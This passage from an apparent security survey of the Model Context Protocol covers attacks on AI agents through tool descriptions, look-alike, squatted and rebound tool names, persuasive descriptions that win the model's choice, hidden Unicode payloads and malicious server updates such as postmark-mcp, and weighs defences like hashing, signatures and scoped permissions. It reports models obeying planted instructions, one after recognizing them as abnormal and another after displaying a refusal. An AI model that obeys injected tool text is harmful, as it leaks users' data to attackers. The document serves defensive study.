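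Li and Gao tested the hosts Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested a fourth host, Claude Desktop, with Claude Sonnet 4 only. They ran each attack five times for each pair of host and model, which can show that an attack works but gives only a rough idea of how often it succeeds.

None of the four hosts checked that a tool still existed before trying to call it. If the user removed a server and reopened an old conversation, the model could find the removed tool's name in the history and request it. The host then attempted the call, which failed.

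The researchers also planted instructions in tool descriptions, with three aims: to make the agent misuse the host's own tools, such as the one for reading files; to extract the system prompt, tool list or conversation; and to misuse another server's tools. Adding up the runs for each model gives these totals:

| Model | Host's own tools | Prompt, tool list or conversation | Another server's tools |
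|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Overall, the attacks succeeded in 113 of 150 runs. When the planted text was in an error message from the tool, they succeeded in 132 of 150. Gemini sometimes recognized the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning and followed them anyway.

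Description shadowing worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, with one failure for GPT-4o on Windsurf. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but at other times displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. Every host except Cline hid call details by default, so a user whose email had gone to the attacker saw only that the agent had sent it.

These results are for models from 2025, and Shaikh and Montaruli's tests showed that newer ones can be much more resistant. Better models don't fix flaws in the hosts, though. A better model wouldn't have helped with Cursor's name clash, because the model had already chosen the right tool.

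### Names that change hands

Researchers use several overlapping terms for problems with names, as *MCP-38* points out. Four situations are worth separating, because they call for different remedies:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact collision | Two servers both offer `search` |
| Look-alike name | A new server offers `issue_refunds` beside the company's `issue_refund` |
| Squatting | A stranger publishes a server under the name of the company's courier, which hasn't published one |
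| Rebinding | The courier's server keeps its name and listing, but a stranger's code now runs behind them |

An agent might confuse tools with similar names even if nobody chose those names to deceive. Microsoft Research gives the example of `search`, `web_search`, `bing_search` and `google_search`. A prefix lets the host's software distinguish these tools, but it doesn't indicate to the model which one the user meant.

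Li and Gao collected listings for 67,057 servers in late June and early July 2025 to see how often registries make squatting and rebinding possible. The listings came from mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP, Smithery and npm, a general catalogue of JavaScript software. The official MCP Registry hadn't opened yet.

On npm, developers informally mark MCP servers by adding "mcp" or "mcp-server" before or after a product's name. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in these additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Anyone may write a server for a popular product, so this isn't evidence that any of the packages were malicious. But a user can't tell from the name which package, if any, comes from the company that makes the product.

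Rebinding was possible because the other registries, apart from Smithery, mostly link to code on GitHub. When a developer deletes a GitHub account, its name becomes available to others after 90 days, but a registry may keep listing the developer's server. Li and Gao found 212 such listings. In another 304, the developer had renamed the account and GitHub was redirecting visitors from the old name, which a stranger could claim. Together, the two groups are about 1% of the 52,539 listings in these four registries, although the same server can appear in more than one.

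A few servers were exposed more directly because their developers had pasted their own GitHub access tokens into the setup examples on mcp.so. Li and Gao found nine of these tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. An attacker could have used those five to change the developers' code. In a later check, Li and Gao found only one token, which had expired.

All of these figures count servers that someone could have taken over. Li and Gao didn't take over any themselves, and they don't report finding any that an attacker had taken over. Still, 1% is a substantial share for a weakness that users can't see. Someone who installed the courier's server from an outdated listing would see the right name and description, and the host would give the server a normal prefix.

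### Winning the model's choice

A tool can also take another's place without imitating its name. When several tools could do a job, the model uses their definitions to choose among them.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model uses the tool. They took tasks that came with one suitable tool, added a copy of it, and edited only the copy's description. The edits they tried were claims of effectiveness, priority and active maintenance, usage examples, famous names, user numbers, and changes of length and tone. They tested each pair of tools in both orders because models favor certain positions in a list. With two identical tools, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

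Claims of effectiveness and priority worked best. The strongest version made GPT-4.1 use the edited tool 7.5 times as often as the original, and combining several kinds of edit raised this to 12.2 times. The model still completed about as many tasks correctly as before, so a user had no reason to notice the switch. Effects varied between models. For example, famous names raised GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44% but made almost no difference to the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

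*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested competition between tools in a real host, Cline. Each test put a manipulated server alongside five others that did the same job, and the tests covered eight kinds of server and five models. When the manipulated server's description began with blunt self-praise, the models chose it every time in almost all settings. When software rewrote the description as subtler advertising, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the server 91.9% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.8%, but GPT-4o only 22.2%.

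The researchers compare these rates with a baseline of 16.7%, which assumes that six equivalent servers would each be chosen a sixth of the time. That assumption is doubtful because list position strongly affects models' choices, though position alone can hardly explain rates above 90% across eight kinds of server. Reviewing the descriptions wouldn't reliably have caught the manipulation. Language models acting as reviewers flagged 37.5% of the blunt descriptions and 10% of the honest originals, but at most 5% of the subtle advertisements.

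In a small further test, six of eight competing servers used these tricks, and three of the five models chose a plainly described server instead. Perhaps heavy advertising becomes less persuasive when most tools use it, but this test covered only one kind of server.

In a large catalogue, the search has to return an attacker's tool before the model can choose it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack designed for this case. Software writes the tool's description in two parts, one to match likely searches and the other to persuade the model to choose the tool. It refines the text on stand-in models, without access to the target system.

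Shi and colleagues added one such tool to a library of 9,650. Across eight models, the agent chose it for the intended task 78% to 93% of the time. Both parts of the description mattered. In a test with GPT-4o on a smaller library, the search always found the tool when its description had only the part written for searches, but the model chose it 5% of the time. With only the persuasive part, the model chose it 63% of the time, and with both parts, 99%. The defenses they tried did little. In one test, a detector for unnatural text missed 86% of the malicious descriptions, probably because they read like ordinary prose.

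These experiments imply different degrees of harm. A provider that exaggerates may only be advertising, and the user may still get a good weather forecast from it. The harm is greater if the selected tool is malicious or receives private information. At the help desk, if the agent sent a web-search server a request meant for the ticket server, the web-search server would receive the customer's name even if it returned useful results.

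### Do newer models choose better?

Later experiments found that 2026 models are still easy to influence. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Wang added several kinds of praise, none containing a checkable fact, to a tool's description. As a result, the share of trials in which the model picked that tool rose by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

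Praise in a tool's description could lead a model to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise made nano pick it 51% of the time, up from 16%. In one case, the task involved a 300 MB file and the tool accepted at most 5 MB. But neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much its description praised it.

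Li, Qiao and Gao looked beyond descriptions. In August and September 2026, they gave five models a choice of equivalent tools that differed in just one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input schema. They then estimated the effect of each change separately from the effect of position, using this formula:

```
P(model picks tool i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
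```

Here x_i is 1 if tool *i* has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of that difference, and γ_i is the effect of being in position *i*. The sum in the denominator covers all the tools on offer. A β of 0 means the change made no difference, and each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.7.

Input schemas had the largest and most consistent effect. Among the statistically clear results, the median effect changed the odds of selection by a factor of about 46 for schemas (3.82 in log-odds) and about 4 for server names (1.48). For example, renaming an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of selections from an expected half to between 1% and 10%, probably because `recipient_id` suggests an account number, while the request contained an email address. Renaming the field to `receiver` had little effect.

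Tool names rarely affected which tool a model chose. When three tools for creating an issue differed only in their names, four of the five models chose the first on the list in 79% to 96% of trials. This suggests that copying a tool's name does little to make a model choose the copy, and that name shadowing works mainly on hosts that route calls by name and on people choosing from a registry. But the test used only ordinary names for such tools, so a famous company's name might have more effect.

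Position effects are also hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the first of two tools in some of Li, Qiao and Gao's tests, but in Wang's tests it chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. A host therefore can't correct for position with a fixed adjustment for each model.

A tool's ability to do the job affects whether models choose it. When a request involved sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

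### Making the contest fairer

Software can rewrite descriptions neutrally before the model reads them. *ToolTweak* (2025) repeats Faghih and colleagues' experiment and reports that edited tools got up to about 6.5 times as many calls as the originals. After neutral rewriting, they got slightly fewer. But rewriting the description doesn't change the input schema, and the newer results suggest the schema can matter more.

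Wang proposes that registries list each tool's limits in separate fields and keep sales language away from the model. In tests with numerical limits, this raised nano's rate of picking a capable tool from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano picked a capable tool 84% of the time from ordinary descriptions without it. A "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four of five models. Warning the model in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners helped with only one model.

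Wang's other proposal, randomizing the order of tools, conflicts with MCP's recommendation that servers list tools in a stable order to reduce processing. A host could compromise by shuffling the servers once for each user and then keeping that order. No provider would then come first for everyone, though each user's agent would still favor the providers listed first for that user.

### Permission for one server's tool

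These measures don't control which server may receive a call. A host can do that by identifying each tool by a pair (*s*, *t*), where *s* is an identifier the host assigned to the server and *t* is the tool's name. A call in A(*p*) then consists of a server, a tool and arguments. Permission to use (`tickets`, `search`) doesn't cover (`websearch`, `search`), so if the employee clicks "always allow" for one, the host still asks about the other.

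Another possible safeguard is to verify publishers, as the official MCP Registry does when it checks who controls a namespace. The measures solve different problems:

| Problem | Host-assigned identifier | Verified publisher | Permission for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact collision | Solves it, if the host uses it to make the call | Doesn't help | Blocks servers that nobody approved |
| Look-alike or squatted name | Doesn't help | Helps people who check the publisher | Blocks the tool, unless someone approved it by mistake |
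| Rebinding | Doesn't help | Helps if the host checks again later | Helps only if the host notices the change |
| Persuasive definition | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Limits the model to approved tools |

Permission for the pair is the most useful of the three because it works even if the model chooses the wrong tool. A newly added server receives no calls until someone approves it, however persuasive its description is. The protection is weaker between two approved tools. If the employee may use both the ticket search and the web search, the host will let the model send Maria Lopez's name to the web-search company unless a further check detects customer data in the query.

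People also need to see which server they are approving. When Zed's developers added prefixes to the tool names the model receives, the interface kept showing the original names. Adobe's *tool naming conventions* tells users that they can generally ignore the prefix because the agent chooses the server. That is convenient in everyday use but bad advice for an approval dialog, where the prefix may be the only sign of whether a call will search the company's tickets or send a customer's name to a stranger's server.

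Rebinding is the hardest to solve, because *s* is only a label. MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so according to *MCP-38*, trust depends on the server's web address or its location on the user's computer. If someone edits the host's settings so that `tickets` points to a new address, the old permissions shouldn't carry over. The host can enforce this by storing the address or software package with the label and asking for approval again when either changes.

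This still wouldn't catch every case that Li and Gao describe. Some local servers download their latest version each time they start, so the code can change while the package name stays the same. A GitHub account can also pass to a new owner without its address changing. Checking that the publisher controls the account identifies only the current owner, who may not be the person whose server the company reviewed.

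## What does a person approve when they approve a tool?

When a person clicks "allow" on a tool, the host has to record which tool they approved. If it records only the tool's name, the approval still applies after the provider changes the tool's definition or the code behind it. Security researchers call such a change a "rug pull" when the provider makes it maliciously.

Many hosts don't ask users to approve tool calls by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 development kits for building agents). With default settings, seven of them, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask the user before an ordinary MCP call. Another 32, including all 16 kits, have no approval step by default, though developers can switch one on in seven of the kits. A server can also send the user a question through the host, for example to confirm a deletion,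 but only six of those 32 hosts show such questions by default. On the other 26, installing the server may be the only approval a user gives.

### Five things an approval can attach to

Suppose the help desk adds an outside company's email server, which offers a tool called `send_email`. When an employee approves it, the host could attach the approval to any of these:

| The approval attaches to | What it leaves open | Example |
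|---|---|---|
| The server | Its tools, their definitions and its code | The provider adds `export_contacts`, and the agent may use it |
| The tool's name | The definition and the code | `send_email` gains an input that asks for the whole conversation |
| The definition | The code and the arguments | The definition stays the same, but the server starts keeping a copy of each email |
| The running code | The arguments | The agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person |
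| One call with its arguments | What the server does with the call | The employee approves an email, and the server also sends it to someone else |

The previous section identified a tool by the pair (*s*, *t*), the server's identifier and the tool's name. A host could approve a particular definition of that tool, a particular version of the server's code, or both, and still ask for approval of each call.

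Approving each call gives the employee the most control over what the agent requests, but it takes the most clicks. It doesn't control what the server does with the email it receives, which is limited only by the server's code and credentials.

### When the screen and the model get different text

An approval means little if the person can't see what the model will receive. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether what the person sees can differ from what the model receives. The eight test attacks put misleading content in tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages, and a definition that changed after approval. Rashidi's own client connected to servers built with three Python libraries: the low-level and high-level interfaces of MCP's official development kit, and a separate package called fastmcp.

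| Outcome | Attacks, out of eight |
|---|---|
| The content reached the text that a host would give the model | 8 |
| It got past a simple keyword filter | 4 |
| It was missing from the approval view but still reached the model | 1 |
| The protocol forced a new approval | 0 |

The results were the same with all three libraries. The attack that the approval view missed used characters that most software doesn't display, so a reviewer would have seen only a harmless description of a code-formatting tool. The model would have received that description plus the hidden instructions.

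Rashidi's "approval view" was a program that removed invisible characters, on the assumption that ordinary screens don't show them, rather than a real product's approval dialog. The experiment also didn't include a model, so it shows that hidden text can arrive, not that a model would obey it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks hidden this way never worked. The zero in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of the eight attacks changed a definition after approval.

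The gap is still worth closing because a host can do so without judging whether a description is malicious. Rashidi recommends that approval screens show a placeholder for any character they can't display, or reject the definition. Neither measure would help a user who approves a long description without reading it.

Cursor, a shipped product, has had a similar problem with its installation dialog. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025), a specially made link could make Cursor skip its usual security warning and hide the commands it would run if the user accepted a new server. The flaw affected versions up to 1.7.28 and has a severity rating of 8.8 out of 10. A few months earlier, Delimarsky (2025) had proposed in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that hosts get explicit consent before running any command that installs a local server. The proposal is now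 final, but such consent protects users only if the dialog shows the real command.

### The Cursor approval that survived a change

A Cursor project can include a settings file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Cursor used to ask the user to approve each new entry once. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name alone. If someone later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one each time the user opened the project, without asking again.

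Developers often share projects, so a colleague, or an intruder using a colleague's account, could replace a harmless command that everyone had approved. Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point used this flaw to gain lasting access to a test victim's machine.

*Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), MITRE's record of the flaw, gives it a severity rating of 7.2, near the bottom of the "high" range. One reason the rating isn't higher is that the attacker needed permission to change the shared project or files on the victim's computer. In the same record, CISA noted no known exploitation as of 4 August 2025. Check Point had reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Since then, any change to an entry, even an added space, has triggered a new prompt.

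The fix ties approval to the exact command, but an unchanged command can still run new code if it downloads the server's latest version each time it runs.

### The postmark-mcp update

In September 2025, the developer of an MCP server called postmark-mcp published an update that stole its users' email. The server let agents send messages through Postmark, an email service, and was available on npm, the catalogue of JavaScript software. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft, 15 versions worked as users expected before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious software, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

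The developer didn't work for Postmark. He had copied the code of Postmark's official server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name, so users who thought they were installing Postmark's own software had chosen the wrong publisher before the rug pull began.

It isn't clear how many people lost email. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were stolen from about 300 organizations. But one organization can download a package many times. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total and dated the upload to 15 September, 11 days before the malicious-software record appeared. Koi warns that a tool can behave well for months before it becomes malicious, but on these dates postmark-mcp did so in less than two weeks.

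Most of the approvals in the table above wouldn't have stopped the theft. Koi found no other change in version 1.0.16, so the tool's name and definition gave no warning. An employee who checked every email before sending it would have seen the right recipient and text, because the server added the hidden recipient afterward. A permission check would have passed too, since the employee was allowed to send the email.

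An approval attached to the code could have helped. If a company had fixed its installation at version 1.0.15, it would have stayed on the clean version until someone approved the update. To catch the change, that person would have had to read the code and notice the new line.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this didn't remove it from computers that already had it. Koi told users to uninstall it and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

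### What MCP's change notice guarantees

A server can tell clients that its tools have changed by sending a `list_changed` notification. The whole message can be as short as this:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed" }
```

The message doesn't identify the tool that changed or describe the change. To find out, the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with an earlier copy.

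A client may never get the notice that a server's tool list has changed. The Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that servers send it, and only to clients that have subscribed. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) requires a server to confirm which kinds of notice it will send, leaving out any it doesn't support. A subscription ends when the connection closes, and the July release removed the feature that let web servers resend missed messages, so a client that has been offline should fetch the tool list again when it reconnects.

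Even when the notice arrives, MCP doesn't require the host to ask the user for approval again. Rashidi points out that the notice exists to keep stored lists current. It works well for an honest provider that adds a tool and wants agents to find it. A dishonest provider can change a definition without sending a notice and wait for clients to refresh their lists. Even a notification system working as intended would not have sent a notice about the postmark-mcp update, because the tool list hadn't changed.

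*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the registry it studied doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody can use its records to see how a definition has changed. The registry does keep versions of other fields. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different web host. A new host may only mean that the provider switched hosting companies, but the registry had no way to notify users who had already installed the server.

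### Pinning a definition by its hash

A host can detect a changed definition without the provider's help, by a method called pinning. Invariant Labs recommended it in April 2025, in the same post that described the Cursor demonstrations. It uses a hash, or digest, which is a short string computed from a longer text. Any edit to the text almost certainly produces a different hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly write a second text that has the same one. Pinning a tool takes four steps:

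1. When the user approves the tool, the host puts the definition into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, so that harmless differences in layout don't matter.
2. The host computes the hash and stores it with the server's identifier and the tool's name.
3. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it computes the hash of the current definition.
4. If the hashes match, the approval stands. If they differ, the host keeps the new definition away from the model and asks the user again.

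The approval now belongs to (*s*, *t*, *h*), where *h* = H(*d*) is the hash of the approved definition *d*. It applies to a later definition *d*′ from the server only if H(*d*′) = *h*. Keeping the new definition away from the model matters because instructions planted in it can change how the agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls this one.

The hash has to cover every field that the model or the host uses. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that version 0.4.2 of the scanner MCP-Scan hashed only the description, so it gave no warning if the provider of `send_email` added an input for the whole conversation but left the description unchanged. MCP's TypeScript development kit used a changed input schema without comparing it to the old one, although a developer could add code to inspect new tool lists. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor didn't explain what happens to an approval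 when a tool's definition changes.

Pinning can create a lot of prompts. Suppose an employee's agent has 40 tools, and each definition changes once a month:

| | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 480 |
| Time, at 30 seconds each | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Time, at 3 minutes each | 2 hours | 24 hours |

An employee who has to approve 40 tool changes a month sees about two prompts every working day. If one change in 1,000 were malicious, the employee would see one about every two years, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. By then they would probably be approving changes without reading them. Fifty employees using the same tools would handle 2,000 prompts a month between them. It makes more sense for one person at the company to review the 40 changes for everyone. The host can also group the changes by server and show only the words that differ.

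Ignoring some changes would also reduce the burden. In *SchemaCaps*' test on existing tools, pinning whole definitions produced 2,004 new approval requests, of which 807 were for changes to only the description or title. Pinning just the input schema left 1,197. At the same rate, the employee with 40 tools would get about 24 prompts a month instead of 40. But this would miss changes to the description, which most needs checking because it is where Invariant Labs put its planted instructions.

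SchemaCaps is designed to reduce these prompts. It compares the old and new input schemas and asks the user for approval again only if the update could let the tool do more, or if the comparison is inconclusive. For example, a check of this kind should ask the user if the maximum refund in `issue_refund` rose from $100 to $10,000, but it could accept a reduction to $50. According to the paper, full pinning is simpler and catches some changes that SchemaCaps misses. SchemaCaps silently accepts an update that only edits the tool's description or narrows its inputs, even if the provider has also changed what the tool does.

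Pinning whole definitions seems the better choice for a company with a few dozen tools and someone to review them. An individual with no reviewer may prefer fewer prompts that they will actually read.

### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding digital signatures. The name stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The provider signs each definition with a private key, which it keeps secret, and clients verify the signature with a matching public key. The signed definition includes a version number and the permissions that the tool needs. The client then acts on what it receives:

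| Definition received | Client's response |
|---|---|
| Signature missing or invalid | Hides the tool, warns the user or blocks calls |
| Valid, first time seen | Asks the user |
| Valid, same version and same content | Keeps the approval |
| Valid, same version but different content | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| Valid, newer version | Asks again |
| Valid, older version | Follows the company's policy |

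The signature protects against an intruder who can alter the definition on the server but doesn't have the provider's key. The provider can still sign a changed definition, so the client also stores a hash of the approved content. This lets the client detect a change even when the provider has signed it and kept the old version number.

ETDI can also use OAuth, the standard behind the access tokens described earlier. A sign-in service trusted by the client issues a token for a specific version of a tool and its scopes. If the provider asks for a broader scope, the user has to approve the tool again.

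The proposal's last layer is a policy check before each call. The client submits the call to a separate program, called a policy engine, which permits or denies it based on the tool's identity, the action, the file or account involved, and details such as the user and the time. A help desk could use this to let `send_email` write only to customers. Policies can also limit which tools may call one another and how long a chain of calls may get. This layer doesn't depend on the user understanding the tool's definition, but someone still has to write the policies.

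Bhatt and colleagues built an implementation on MCP's Python development kit to show that the design is feasible, and they reasoned through how it would handle each kind of attack. They ran no experiments, so they have no figures for how many attacks it stops, how much delay it adds or whether users read the new prompts. They acknowledge that checking policies takes time, that somebody has to manage the keys, and that both hosts and providers would have to adopt the system. A host that required signatures would lose every tool whose definition was unsigned.

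*Tool Metadata Poisoning* proposes a similar scheme that is easier for providers because they sign by logging in with an existing account, such as GitHub. A public log records each signature. In a demonstration, the software accepted an unchanged definition and blocked four altered ones, as any correct comparison of hashes would.

The same post explains what a signature can't establish. A tool described as reading a file will pass verification even if it deletes the file, because the software checks only that the description hasn't changed. If an attacker alters the definition before the provider signs it, the planted text gets a valid signature. A signed description can also contain instructions about other tools. Nor does a signature show whether a particular employee may make a particular call. The provider of `issue_refund` can sign its definition without knowing who at the help desk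 may issue refunds.

Signatures might still have helped some users of postmark-mcp. If their hosts had required email tools to be signed with Postmark's own key, they would have rejected the imitation from the first day. But hosts that accepted the developer's key would have allowed the tool both before and after the malicious update.

### When the definition stays the same

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the code on the server. The tool keeps its name and version number and still sets the user's wallpaper, but it now also searches for financial documents and uploads them. If the provider leaves the definition unchanged, ETDI's signature and hash both match, so the client doesn't prompt the user for approval again.

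As a partial remedy, they suggest that the signed definition include a hash of the service's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the answers it returns. The hash would reveal a change to the interface, but the wallpaper provider can upload documents without changing the interface.

For a local server, the host can pin the code itself by storing the package's version and hash. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends this, along with pinning the web host of a remote server. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced similar requirements for its planned Windows 11 registry. Providers would have to sign their code and could not change tool definitions while a server was running. But pinned code misses security fixes until someone approves them. A company that had pinned an early version of the Kubernetes server would still have the flaw that version 3.6.0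 fixed.

Because a remote server's code runs on the provider's machines, a host can't hash it but can test how the server behaves. *ProbeID* (2026) describes software that sends a tool the same requests at different times and compares the answers. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, these checks cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

The comparison is harder with tools whose answers legitimately vary. One tool in the study reported current conditions, and its answers differed from the earlier ones by the maximum amount at every check. The software also accepted four of seven changes that came from updated registry entries, in three cases because it had only one earlier request to compare. Some tools are also awkward to test, since a host can't keep calling `issue_refund` to see whether it still works properly unless the provider offers a test account.

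Comparing answers would probably also have missed the postmark-mcp theft. The tool still sent each email and reported success, so the agent had no sign of the extra recipient. The evidence was in the companies' email logs, where Koi told users to look for messages copied to the developer's domain.

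## How can permission be decided at each call?

A server can decide whether to allow each call by checking whether the caller's access token has the scopes the call needs, or by querying separate software that holds the company's rules. If the token lacks a scope, the server can specify which one, and the user can then decide whether to grant it.

### A refund that needs another scope

Suppose a help-desk supervisor signs in, and the host requests only the scope `tickets:read`. The supervisor may issue refunds, but the agent's token doesn't cover them yet. The server lists `issue_refund` anyway. When the supervisor asks the agent to refund a late delivery, the Model Context Protocol specification describes these steps:

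1. The client sends a `tools/call` request for `issue_refund`, with its token attached.
2. The server sees that the token lacks `refunds:write`. It refuses the call with the web status 403 ("Forbidden") and names the missing scope.
3. The client adds the new scope to the ones it requested before. It asks the authorization server, which issues the tokens, for a token that covers both.
4. A browser window opens, and the supervisor approves or declines.
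5. If the supervisor approves, the client receives the new token and sends the refund request again.

Shortened, the refusal in step 2 looks like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write"
```

This is called step-up authorization. The tool stays on the list the whole time, and only the token changes:

| Moment | Is `issue_refund` listed? | Scopes on the token | Would a refund call run? |
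|---|---|---|---|
| After sign-in | Yes | `tickets:read` | No |
| After the refusal | Yes | `tickets:read` | No |
| If the supervisor declines | Yes | `tickets:read` | No |
| If the supervisor approves | Yes | `tickets:read`, `refunds:write` | Yes, if it passes the server's other checks |

If a junior employee's agent made the same call, it would get the same 403, but this time the authorization server should refuse to issue `refunds:write`, even if the employee approves it. MCP doesn't specify how authorization servers work internally, so the company has to set this up itself. If its server issued any scope that a signed-in user approved, junior employees could authorize their own agents to issue refunds.

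Most of these steps are recommendations, and some hosts have skipped them. In the bug report *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a Cursor user describes seeing the error but finding no way to grant the scope without logging out and starting again. This failure is safe because the call doesn't run, but it gives developers a reason to request every scope at sign-in rather than when a call needs it.

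Frequent step-ups can also be tiresome. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent work out which scopes a whole workflow needs and request them all at once, so that the user sees one prompt instead of several. But the agent would then already have permission to issue refunds while it was still reading tickets, any of which could contain planted text.

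### The step-up that never ended

In step 3, the client has to keep its old scopes. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally of WunderGraph describes what happened with a client that didn't. WunderGraph's MCP server offered one tool for reading employee data, which needed `employees:read`, and another for changing it, which needed `employees:write`. Soormally connected to the server with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript SDK.

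The agent read the data without trouble, but when it tried to change something, the browser kept opening to ask for authorization. Each time, the client replaced its scopes instead of adding to them. Once it had a token for writing, its next read request failed, so it got a token for reading and lost the one for writing.

The specification was partly responsible. At the time, it recommended that servers repeat the client's existing scopes in each refusal, so a client could request just the scopes listed there. WunderGraph's server instead followed an older web standard, in which servers list only the scopes that the request needs. Soormally argued that clients should combine new scopes with their existing ones, because a server can identify what each operation needs but may not keep track of what each client already has.

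The July release adopted this rule (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). The test comes from one implementer's account of one client, but the problem wasn't limited to that client. In May, a developer of GitHub's MCP server wrote that the server would keep repeating existing scopes at least until VS Code's client combined them itself.

A smaller problem with adding scopes is that the token only gets more powerful. After one approved refund, the supervisor's agent can issue more without another step-up. The same GitHub developer pointed out that the specification didn't say whether a client should drop its accumulated scopes when the user has to sign in again. Dropping them would at least return the agent to `tickets:read` from time to time.

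### Why scopes fit tools badly

Step 2 assumes that the server knows which scope a call needs, but this can depend on the call's arguments. pcarleton's *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls* gives the example of a GitHub tool that needs an extra scope for a private repository but not for a public one.

Server toolkits gave developers little help with checking permission at each call. According to pcarleton, developers had to read the raw message, match the tool's name, compare the scopes and write the refusal themselves. The Model Context Protocol working group on tool scopes noted that GitHub does this in a separate layer in front of the toolkit, so its server has to parse each message twice.

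*feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed a standard method for the TypeScript kit. The developer would list the required scopes next to each tool, and the kit would check them before running the tool. This order is necessary because a server must set its status code before it starts sending its response. If a tool turned out to need another scope while it was running, the server couldn't send a 403, although pcarleton had wanted that option.

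The first version of this check let a tool that required two scopes run if the token had either one. A reviewer noticed, and the revised version requires both. Developers can also list broader scopes that include a narrower one, but SamMorrowDrums warned that if a tool needs two scopes and one has a broader alternative, the kit may still allow a call it should refuse.

The proposal was still open on 26 May 2026. On 2 June, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) charter for authorization work listed the Tool Scopes Working Group as active, with its own charter pending. By November, the MCP project had archived the group's channel and moved its topics to a general authorization group. The new charter still lists "whether and how" servers should advertise scopes for each tool as a question to discuss.

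Scopes can also be too broad. In November 2025, SamMorrowDrums proposed labeling about 90 of the GitHub server's tools with the scopes they need. Most of the tools for repositories, issues, pull requests and searches got the same label, `repo`. An agent that received `repo` to read one private issue could therefore use most of those tools. The proposal was closed without being merged.

That proposal would also have let the server list only the tools that the current token covers. But this works against step-up authorization. If `issue_refund` isn't listed, the supervisor's agent won't call it, so the server won't send a 403 and nobody will ask the supervisor for the missing scope. A server that uses step-ups should list the tools that the user could get permission for.

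Sometimes several sets of scopes would do. WunderGraph's *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema*, gives an example in which a token already has `read:employee` and `read:private`, and any of four sets would allow the call:

| Set of scopes | Missing from the token |
|---|---|
| `read:fact`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | `read:fact` |
| `read:fact`, `read:all` | `read:fact`, `read:all` |
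| `read:all`, `read:employee`, `read:private` | `read:all` |
| `read:all` | `read:all` |

WunderGraph's software picks the set with the fewest missing scopes, or the first of them if there is a tie. Here it requests `read:fact`, which is probably the narrowest choice. But it counts scopes regardless of how much each one allows, so if the sets were in a different order, it would request `read:all`, and the user would have to approve much more than the call needs.

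### Asking a policy engine

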